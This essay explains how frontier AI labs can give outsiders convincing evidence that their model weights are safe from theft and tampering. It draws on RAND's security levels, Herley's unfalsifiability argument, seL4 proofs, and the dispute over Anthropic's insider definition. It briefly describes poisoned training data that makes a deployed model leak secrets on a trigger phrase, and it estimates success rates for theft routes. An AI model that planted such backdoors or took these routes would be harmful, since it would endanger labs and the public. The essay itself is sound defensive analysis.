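# How an AI lab can show outsiders that its model security is strong, and what evidence should convince them

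## What a lab has to show, and to whom

AI model security is the protection of a trained AI model against theft and secret alteration. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, say they protect them. But outsiders have little evidence of this besides the lab's word, because the defences are inside private networks and guarded buildings, and a thief can copy a model without removing the original. What other evidence could a lab offer, and how much should it count?

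### Weights, theft and tampering

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Most of what the training paid for is in the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to work out from them.

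Theft also ends the lab's control over how people use the model. A lab that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone with a private copy avoids these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on research secrets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen research idea is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power and engineers to apply it. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked permanently, citing cases at Meta and Mistral.

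Tampering gets less attention but is in some ways worse, because the lab and its customers keep using the compromised model. An attacker who can change the weights or the training data might make the model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen phrase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one version that worries security staff at frontier labs, in which poisoned training data causes a deployed model to leak the lab's research secrets when triggered.

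A lab can use hashes and digital signatures, which RAND lists among the controls for model weights, to help detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes it. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has altered the weights since the lab took the fingerprint, but not that the weights were free of backdoors inserted earlier, during training. RAND's 2024 report leaves tampering out of its scope, so its security levels, strictly speaking, describe only protection against theft. An outsider who worries about sabotage has to ask about it separately.

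A company can copy a model's abilities by sending huge numbers of questions to its public interface and training another model on the answers. This is a separate problem, because the weights never leave the lab. But US agencies have accused six China-based companies of doing it on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

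### Whose security counts

Attackers may be able to reach a lab's models through the cloud company that hosts them, the firms that supply its chips and software, or its own staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts 38 routes to the weights into nine categories and gives expert estimates of how likely a single operation is to succeed by each. For an attack through services or equipment that the target uses, the estimate is 20–40 per cent for a capable lone professional, 60–80 per cent for a criminal syndicate and above 80 per cent for a state agency. For bribery, it is under 20 per cent for the lone professional and 60–80 per cent for both the syndicate and an ordinary state operation.

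These figures are rounded estimates based on opinion, and they assume an average technology company with only basic protection. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. A well-run lab should do better. Even so, the figures make it hard to take seriously a security claim that covers only the lab's own network.

Some past break-ins began outside the victim's own systems. Attackers reached tens of millions of background-check records at the US Office of Personnel Management with a login stolen from a subcontractor. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with an out-of-date media program on an employee's personal computer. RAND expects a lab at the third of its five security levels to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

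Staff are harder to secure than equipment such as air conditioners. A foreign agency can seek an employee's help without revealing who it is, and RAND points out that it can tailor its story to the employee's convictions. For example, its agent might approach someone who thinks AI is moving too fast and pose as an ally who wants to slow it down. Labs have begun to treat this as a counter-espionage problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA.

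### RAND's five attackers and five levels

A claim that a model is secure means little unless it names the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker category with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation | One measure the level demands |
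|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
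| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Outside production use, weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world |

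Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from the first category to the second and a hundredfold from the second to the third, so the steps between levels are uneven. The levels don't cover insiders until SL3, so a lab at SL2 has made no claim about its own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that stage.

The definitions are also worded more cautiously at the top level. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of the relevant kind. This caution reflects disagreement among the 32 experts RAND interviewed. They largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

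In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could use proven technology to build an isolated SL5 centre today, if it only runs finished models. They would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. There is now also a draft standard for SL5. Neither the paper nor the draft shows a commercial lab running its whole business at that level.

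### Who needs the evidence

Six groups of outsiders have a stake in the answer, and they want it for different reasons.

| Who | What they have to decide | Non-public evidence they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether to trust the model with their data and build on it | Large buyers may read audit reports in confidence; small ones see almost nothing |
| Governments | Whether to impose rules, buy the model or restrict it | Potentially everything, if the law or a contract gives them access |
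| Insurers | Whether to cover a theft, at what price and up to what sum | Answers to questionnaires and selected reports, in confidence |
| Investors | Whether a theft could destroy the value of their stake | Large private investors may get briefings; ordinary shareholders see roughly what the public sees |
| Rival labs | Whether to match the lab's precautions, or rely on them in a joint commitment | Very little, since the details are often trade secrets |
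| The public | Whether to accept the lab's assurances or press for regulation | Nothing |

Most of the difficulty is in the right-hand column. A full description of a lab's defences would convince an expert, but it would also help an attacker. RAND accepts that labs have a lot of security information they cannot responsibly share, and from SL4 upwards it expects them to classify details of the weight-protection system as sensitive. So a lab that improves its security may be able to show outsiders less.

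Governments can know things about the attackers that the lab does not. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government could therefore test a lab's defences against methods that no commercial tester has seen. It also has the most options for acting on the results. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and derived four options for AI: binding standards with government inspections and penetration tests, approval of developers for federal use, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. They expect high security only from the binding standards, which would also cost the industry most.

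These options require different evidence. A federal buyer can rely on a periodic audit by an approved assessor and withdraw its approval later. A regulator that wants protection against foreign states needs its own people on site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, recommends a similar arrangement in which federal agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards.

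Some outsiders are also possible routes to the weights. A customer who runs the model on its own premises holds a copy, so the lab's claim depends on that customer's security too. An investor can use a stake as leverage to demand access, which is why RAND wants labs at SL4 to vet their investors. Giving confidential access to every group with a legitimate interest would therefore undermine part of the security that the evidence is supposed to prove, so most of these groups will have to rely on someone else who has examined the evidence.

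### Three claims that sound alike

A lab that announces "industry-leading security in line with recognised standards" is comparing itself with other labs and claiming to comply with standards. It has not said which attackers its security would stop, though a hurried reader might conclude that spies could not steal its models.

A lab can claim that an attack of a given size, by given routes, would probably fail. It can also claim compliance, meaning that it has put in place what a named document requires. An inspector can check compliance far more easily, which is much of its appeal, but compliance shows that the attack would probably fail only if the document's requirements are enough to stop the attacker, and they may not be. RAND, drawing on the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, concludes that the security requirements for American critical infrastructure, and the resources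 behind them, do not consistently keep foreign states out.

Each level on RAND's security scale has a definition, which names the attackers a lab should be able to stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures experts consider the minimum. A lab that says "We are at SL3" could mean either. A lab might carry out every measure on the list and still lose its weights because somebody forgot a copy on a poorly guarded server. Another might stop the same attackers by different means and fail the benchmark. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and recommends them for spotting labs that consistently fall short. A reader should therefore give more weight to a long list of missing measures than to a complete checklist.

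The comparative claim is the weakest of the three for anyone worried about a determined thief. If one lab can stop criminal gangs and its competitors can stop only amateurs, that lab is the most secure, but an intelligence agency can still steal its model. The present leaders may be in a similar position. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times*'s sources put both labs at or just below SL3.

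A lab can be much more secure than its peers and still be likely to lose its model weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attempt to steal them has a 20 per cent chance of success at an average lab and a 5 per cent chance at the best lab. After twenty independent attempts, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, at the average lab and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, at the best. Real attempts are not independent, since labs learn from the attempts they catch and attackers learn from the ones that fail, so these figures are only illustrative. But RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year across all their targets, so twenty attempts on a target this valuable is not an absurd assumption.

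An average score can also hide a weakness. A lab could be ahead of its rivals on encryption, monitoring and physical guards but behind them on vetting staff. A sensible scoring system might still rank it first, but an attacker would bribe an employee. RAND stresses that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

Having stronger security than other labs helps against a thief who will take any model and prefers the easiest to steal. It helps much less against a state that wants one lab's model in particular. An insurer can use a ranking of labs to charge riskier clients more, but it still needs an absolute estimate of the risk before deciding how large a loss it could bear. A government deciding whether a dangerous model would be safe from a foreign intelligence service needs a claim about the lab's security against that specific attacker.

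## Why no observation can confirm that a system is secure

Suppose a lab claims that its model is secure, and a year passes with no news of a theft. The defences may have worked, no capable attacker may have tried, or someone may have copied the weights without being noticed. An outsider can't tell which of these happened. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that all of computer security has a version of this problem, and that watching for longer does not solve it.

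### Herley's asymmetry

A successful break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because calling it secure predicts that nothing bad will ever happen. Herley gives the example of a six-character password on a bank account. Someone who predicts that a thief will guess it could turn out to be right tomorrow, but no number of years without a break-in can prove them wrong. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't show that the password is good or refute people who would call it bad.

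Software can also seem secure until someone examines it more closely. By November 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 software flaws that Anthropic (2026) had found and was reporting to the software's maintainers.

Much security advice takes the form "without measure X, you are not secure". To refute this, someone would have to show that a system without X is secure, which no observation can do. A break-in at a company without X seems to support the advice, but the absence of one doesn't refute it, because the adviser can say that a break-in is still to come.

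The weaker claim that X improves security has much the same problem. If companies with X suffer fewer break-ins, that supports the claim, but if there is no difference, its defenders can explain why. X may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats do. Attackers may have had an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. There are only a few frontier labs, so no study of model weight theft will ever have a sample that large.

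As a result, lists of security measures only grow, because a new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a measure and no observation is a reason to remove one. Advice that is sensible for any single account can become absurd when applied to all of them. Using a different password for every account stops a breach of one from spreading to the others, but Herley cites a calculation that someone who did this with 100 random passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Experts can't easily say which advice to drop, either. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 experts differed greatly on which recommendations to users mattered most.

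RAND's benchmarks are lists of this kind. If one of the measures for SL3 were useless, no lab would ever learn this from experience. The lists still reflect a lot of expert judgement, but a missing measure is evidence that a lab's security is weak only if someone can describe an attack that the measure would stop and nothing else at the lab would.

Model security is a harder case than the ones Herley had in mind. His argument depends on people recognising a bad outcome when it occurs, as a bank customer does when money goes missing. But a lab may not notice that someone has copied its weights. So outsiders may be unable to observe that a lab is insecure, just as they can't observe that it is secure.

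### Claims that an attack can refute

Herley's argument doesn't apply to a lab's claim that its defences are *enough* to stop a particular kind of attack, because a successful attack would prove that claim false. For example, if a lab claims that ten experienced professionals with $1 million and six months could not copy the weights over the internet, a hired team that fits this description can test the claim by trying to copy them.

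This works only if the lab specifies the attacker and the result precisely. Herley's example of a useless condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". When an attack fails, a pessimist can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A lab can use the same vagueness after a theft by saying that the thief was more capable than anyone could have expected.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), called the argument "both true and not true". He accepted most of it but pointed out that people can still estimate which measures give more protection for the money, even if this is "often more of an art than a science". Herley agreed in the comments and asked for more work on when a lack of visible benefit should count as evidence of waste. Another commenter, Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, noted that one can test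 the claim that a programming language prevents buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, but not the claim that no programming language is secure.

Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) asks how security research could become more scientific. Drawing on the practice of other sciences, it argues that researchers should say in advance what observation would prove them wrong, and should judge a theory by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions sound.

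In the late 1970s two researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, assuming that this would push users towards random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which protected them well but meant that nobody could easily check whether the first rule was working. Organisations imposed that rule for decades before researchers measured its effect and found that it did not work as predicted. Labs face the same difficulty whenever the secrecy that protects a defence also hides whether it works.

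Herley and van Oorschot dispute the objection that security cannot be a normal science because its opponents are intelligent and adapt. They reply that living things and armies also face adversaries, and that people in unscientific fields often claim their field is special. Their standard is modest enough for a lab to meet. For instance, a lab could predict that its monitoring would detect a bulk copy of the weights within an hour, then test this by having someone start a copy without warning the monitoring team.

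If the monitoring team catches the copy, the claim has survived one test. How strongly that supports the claim depends on how good the attempt was and on what can be inferred statistically from a small number of tests.

### What a mathematical proof leaves open

A mathematical proof might confirm that a system is secure, even though observation cannot. In formal verification, people write a proof that a program meets an exact specification, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every possible input, including those that no one has tested.

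The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its code does what its specification requires. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues then proved that a program running on it cannot obtain another program's data unless the system's configuration allows it. Their proof assumes an attacker who controls every program on the machine, can make the programs work together, and knows all of the system's code.

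Spectre, a flaw in the design of many modern processors, became public in January 2018. To save time, these processors predict which instructions come next and run them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data that the early run loaded into the cache, a small, fast memory, stays there. An attacker can then time memory reads to work out what is in the cache, and infer a secret from that.

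*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) illustrates the problem with a few lines of code that check that a position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. As written, the code can never read past the end of the list, but a real processor may guess the result of the check and read past the end before the check has finished. A researcher whose model left out this guessing could have written a correct proof that the program disturbs only its own part of the cache, and the chip would still have leaked information.

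The seL4 confidentiality proof remained valid after Spectre, because Murray and colleagues had assumed that the hardware was correct and had excluded leaks through timing. They had also warned that their proof was "not an iron-clad statement of general security". Spectre instead undermined the inference from the theorem to the security of a real machine. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, therefore goes too far in writing that Spectre violated the system's guarantee of confidentiality, but is right that, in practice, a system with a proof of confidentiality could still leak secrets.

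The gap was already known. According to CSIRO's *Crisis*, a blog post from Australia's national science agency, two of the agency's researchers had warned in a September 2017 paper that operating systems could not prevent timing leaks on existing processors. Anyone who had read the proof's list of assumptions knew where a problem might lie. A proof is useful to outsiders largely because it replaces doubt about thousands of lines of code with a short list of assumptions that people can examine one at a time. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that about 340 lines of low-level code on one family of chips and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works correctly and has not been tampered with.

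Flaws have since turned up in these same places. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three security fixes. Two of the flaws affected versions of the system that come with proofs, and one could crash the whole machine. Both were in operations that the proofs assume to be correct. The third was in a version without proofs. Writing about the next release in *seL4 News*, the foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting flaws and describes an audit of code that the proofs do not cover.

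*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that work to extend the seL4 proofs to timing leaks was still unfinished, more than eight years after Spectre. The original approach had broken the existing proofs in hundreds of places. Physical attacks are another gap. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. Gernot Heiser writes in *seL4* (2026) that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave like this.

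Proofs also take a lot of work. Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, estimates that the first seL4 proof took 11 person-years for about 8,500 lines of code, not counting reusable tools. The work grows with the square of the size of the specification, and mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. A lab might therefore prove something about one small component that guards the weights, but not about everything around it. A proof about software also wouldn't rule out an engineer stealing the weights on a disk.

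Experts who call a system "proved secure" usually mean that it can withstand attacks by someone with specified powers, but people who hear the phrase tend to assume that it can withstand every possible attack. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even specialists need time to see what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. If a lab offers outsiders a proof, they should first ask for the list of assumptions, and should give the proof little weight if there isn't one.

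### How much a clean record is worth

Herley's argument is about what observation can prove or refute. Most outsiders have to decide how far to trust a lab before anything is proved, so they need a way to weigh evidence that is only suggestive. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the lab is secure, divided by the probability of seeing it if the lab is not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the lab is secure, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is not, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

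To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds you gave before seeing the evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who thinks a lab's security is equally likely to be strong or weak starts at odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of strong security moves them to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

Here is the calculation for a lab with no publicly known thefts. All the numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real lab. A strong lab has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in any year and a weak lab has a 20 per cent chance. A quarter of thefts become public, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of a year with no public theft is then:

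- strong lab: 1 − (0.02 × 0.25) = 0.995
- weak lab: 1 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.95

The likelihood ratio for one clean year is 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. For five clean years it is (0.995/0.95)⁵, or about 1.26. If every theft became public, the five-year ratio would be (0.98/0.80)⁵, or about 2.8.

| What the outsider sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the lab is strong, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
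| One clean year, a quarter of thefts public | 1.05 | 51% |
| Five clean years, a quarter of thefts public | 1.26 | 56% |
| Five clean years, every theft public | 2.8 | 73% |
| One year with a public theft, a quarter of thefts public | 0.1 | 9% |

The weak lab is ten times as likely to lose its weights as the strong one, but five clean years hardly distinguish them. The last row shows Herley's asymmetry in numbers. On these assumptions, about fifty clean years would be needed to offset the evidence from one public theft.

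The result depends heavily on what share of thefts becomes public, and that share may differ between the two labs. A lab with poor security probably has poor monitoring too. Suppose the strong lab detects and discloses every theft, while only one in ten thefts from the weak lab becomes public. Each lab then has a 98 per cent chance of a clean year, so a clean record is no evidence of strong security. If even fewer of the weak lab's thefts became public, a clean record would be slight evidence of weak security.

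The same method works for other kinds of evidence, which should count for less the more easily a weak lab could also have produced them. A statement that a lab "takes security extremely seriously" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a weak lab would publish the same words.

### Why buyers don't pay for security they can't see

If outsiders can't tell strong labs from weak ones, the strong labs have trouble charging more for their better security. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $5,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realise that most of the remaining cars are bad and lower their offers. In the end only the bad cars, or "lemons", sell,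 even though some buyers would have paid $10,000 for a good one.

A used car's quality is already fixed when it reaches the market, but a lab can choose how much to spend on security, so the result here is that labs spend too little. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that strong security costs a lab $100 million a year, and that its customers would together pay an extra $150 million a year if they knew they were getting it. Both sides would gain. But if customers can't tell, and think there is an even chance that any given lab has strong security, they will pay any lab only an extra $75 million a year. A lab that buys the security then loses $25 million a year, while a lab that doesn't keeps the $75 million. So labs don't buy it, and customers come to expect this and stop paying extra.

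A clean record does little to show that a lab's security is strong. On the earlier assumptions, a weak lab has a 77 per cent chance of five clean years, so that record raises customers' estimate of the chance that the lab is strong only from 50 to 56 per cent. The increase adds less than $9 million a year to what they would pay.

Real labs have other reasons to protect their weights, since a theft could let rivals catch up. But much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who aren't the lab's customers and have no say in its budget. The example also makes a favorable assumption about customers, since many of them care mainly about their own data and might pay nothing extra to protect the weights.

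Akerlof suggested guarantees as one remedy. A promise to pay for repairs costs the seller of a good car little and the seller of a lemon a lot, so a seller's willingness to make it is some evidence that the car is good. Certificates can work the same way if weak firms find them harder to get, though some have attracted weak firms instead.

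## Stating a security claim that can be checked

An attack can refute a security claim only if people can agree afterwards that the claim has failed. "We have industry-leading security" is too vague for that. To make its claim checkable, a lab has to name the asset it is protecting, the attackers the claim covers and excludes, the places that hold the asset, the period the claim applies to, the chance of failure the lab accepts, and the events that would refute the claim.

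### The parts of a checkable claim

A lab that claims its model weights are secure should state whether the claim covers checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and compressed versions, which take up less space and work nearly as well. Otherwise, if someone stole one of these, the lab could insist that nobody had stolen its model. The lab should also state whether it is promising only that nobody will copy the weights, or also that nobody will alter them.

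A description of the attackers should give their number, skill, money, time and starting access. A lab can use one of RAND's categories to describe outside attackers, but it still has to specify which people with legitimate access it is guarding against, and whether they all work for the lab.

A security claim should say which places it covers. Many of the machines that run a popular model belong to cloud companies, so a claim about "our systems" may leave out most copies of the weights. The lab can publish the kinds of places that hold weights, without their addresses, and give an auditor the full list.

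Staff, software and suppliers change, so a claim needs an end date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, requires the company to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year. But a theft may go unnoticed for a long time, so the lab should count any theft during the period the claim covers against the claim, even if it is discovered later.

No lab can promise that the chance of theft is zero, and a percentage means little unless the lab states whether it applies to each attempt or to the whole year. If a lab expects twenty independent attempts in a year and wants to keep the risk for the year at 5 per cent, each attempt must have no more than about a 0.26 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95^(1/20)).

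A theft can happen even when the risk is only 5 per cent, so a lab could dismiss any single theft as bad luck. To prevent this, it should commit in advance to treating one theft as refuting its claim. It can also name other events that would refute the claim and are easier to observe than a real theft, such as a hired team copying a dummy file.

An imaginary lab might then replace "we have industry-leading security" with this:

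> During 2027, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that anyone in these three groups will copy a usable version of Model M: criminal gangs of up to ten professionals with $1 million and six months; any one of our employees or contractors acting alone; and our cloud hosts' staff, including managers who order a theft. This claim covers every machine that holds the weights, including our cloud hosts'. We make no claim about foreign intelligence agencies, our own staff conspiring with each other, or people who imitate the model by training on its answers. We will withdraw the claim if the weights turn up elsewhere, if a test team working within these limits copies a dummy file that we protect in the same way as the weights, or if anyone finds weights on a machine missing from our auditor's list.

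This claim is more useful than the original, although it sounds weaker because the lab admits that it might lose its model to spies. A government worried about spies now knows that the lab's security isn't enough, and a customer worried about criminals has something to test. The 5 per cent is the lab's own judgement, since nobody can measure it directly, so outsiders need to see how the lab reached it.

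### An assurance case and its weakest step

An assurance case is a written argument that links a top claim to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to evidence. The imaginary lab's top claim is its 5 per cent figure, which it divides into separate limits for five routes to the weights.

| Route | Sub-claim | Evidence | Highest chance of theft in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked staff account | An outsider who controls one employee's laptop and login cannot obtain the weights | Records of two people approving every access; a test that starts from an employee's laptop | 1% |
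| Tampered software | Code that nobody has reviewed cannot run on machines that hold weights | A sample of running programs, traced back to reviewed code through digital signatures | 1% |
| Lone insider | No employee can copy the weights without a second person's help | The same approval records; a staged attempt by a trusted engineer | 1% |
| Stolen equipment | A disk or server taken from a building contains no readable weights | An inspection of the encryption and of where the lab keeps the keys | 0.5% |
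| Cloud host's staff | The host's technicians and managers cannot read weights from running machines | Contracts, the host's audit reports, checks on the hardware | 1.5% |

The limits add up to 5 per cent, so if each one holds, the chance of theft by at least one route is at most 5 per cent, even if the routes are not independent. A reader who thinks the chance of theft through the cloud host's staff is 10 per cent can reject the top claim without looking at the other four rows.

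Labs already publish some of the evidence needed for a case like this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. But it called these limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough only over time. In May 2025 they were therefore weak evidence that an intruder could not get the weights out.

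Anthropic matches its measures to the criteria in its own policy, such as monitoring and audits. This is mostly evidence of compliance and lacks an argument that the measures would stop the attackers in question. The policy requires an internal "Safeguards Report" to make that argument. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the argument succeeds, and the public gets a summary.

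The row about the cloud host is the weakest in the imaginary case. A lab can inspect its own approval records, but it learns what the host's staff do mainly from documents that the host supplies. Anthropic's published evidence is a list of controls that its partners "must" have, including protection against insiders, activity logs and penetration tests. This list is good evidence of what Anthropic demands, but weaker evidence of what happens inside the data centres. The lab's other defences also help less against the host's staff. For example, a limit on network traffic would not stop a technician at the machine from copying its memory onto another device.

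The case also assumes that there are no routes beyond those in the table. No evidence can prove this, for the reasons Herley gives, but a reader can look for gaps by comparing the table with a list someone else drew up, such as RAND's 38 routes.

### What Anthropic promised

In November 2025, a public dispute about Anthropic's policy focused on the security of cloud hosts. The policy sets "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), groups of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 applies, for instance, to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

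Anthropic specified which attackers it meant by "most". It included activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad methods without singling out a target. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic also has to document how models on a partner's machines meet the same criteria.

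On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the part about insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. It defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", regardless of skill, so a new engineer who can request that access counts as one.

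Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It reasoned that the danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. Anthropic didn't say how many employees that was. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard to one it could meet, but outsiders had no way to check.

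Excluding insiders also weakens the promise about outsiders. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the lab can't stop an employee from stealing the weights, it may not be able to stop a gang with that employee's login, even though it promised to stop gangs.

### The dispute over who is an insider

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy promised to stop corporate espionage teams and made no exception for companies that host Anthropic's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions, so the weights were presumably in many of their data centres. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing,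 could alter the access logs and get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could then extract the weights.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised to protect against a class of attackers, whatever their motives, and wasn't doing so. He didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would consider attempting such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

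Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post: "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments." He added that cloud environments were no different and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply should hardly change a reader's mind, because the same protections could apply everywhere and still not guard against the cloud companies' executives, if ASL-3 never covered them. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote to him that the May change dealt with the concerns in the post.

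Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued in the comments that the attack was out of scope because of the May change. Habryka objected that "insider" plainly meant Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors, and that sending weights to another company doesn't turn its employees into insiders. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a broader reading. He also found one passage in RAND's report on securing weights that seemed to allow for insiders who aren't employees, but nearly all the others mentioned only employees.

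They also disagreed about how many people Karnofsky's definition would exclude from the promise. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, where readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy's wording was about access to *systems that process* weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still didn't know why the policy used the other wording.

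So there were three possible definitions, and they give different answers about the same theft.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does a theft by a cloud technician with no permission to handle weights break the promise? | Does a theft by a cloud engineer with that permission break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, who can reach systems that process weights | No | No |
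| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Yes | No |

Part of the dispute was technical. One commenter argued that Amazon had designed its servers so that none of its staff could access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. An auditor could have investigated this, for example by having a team try to copy the weights from a machine in a Google data centre. But even if the team had succeeded, the two sides could still have disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its promise, because that depended on the definition.

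Anthropic also kept the power to choose the definition. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next version. It commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its security is good enough.

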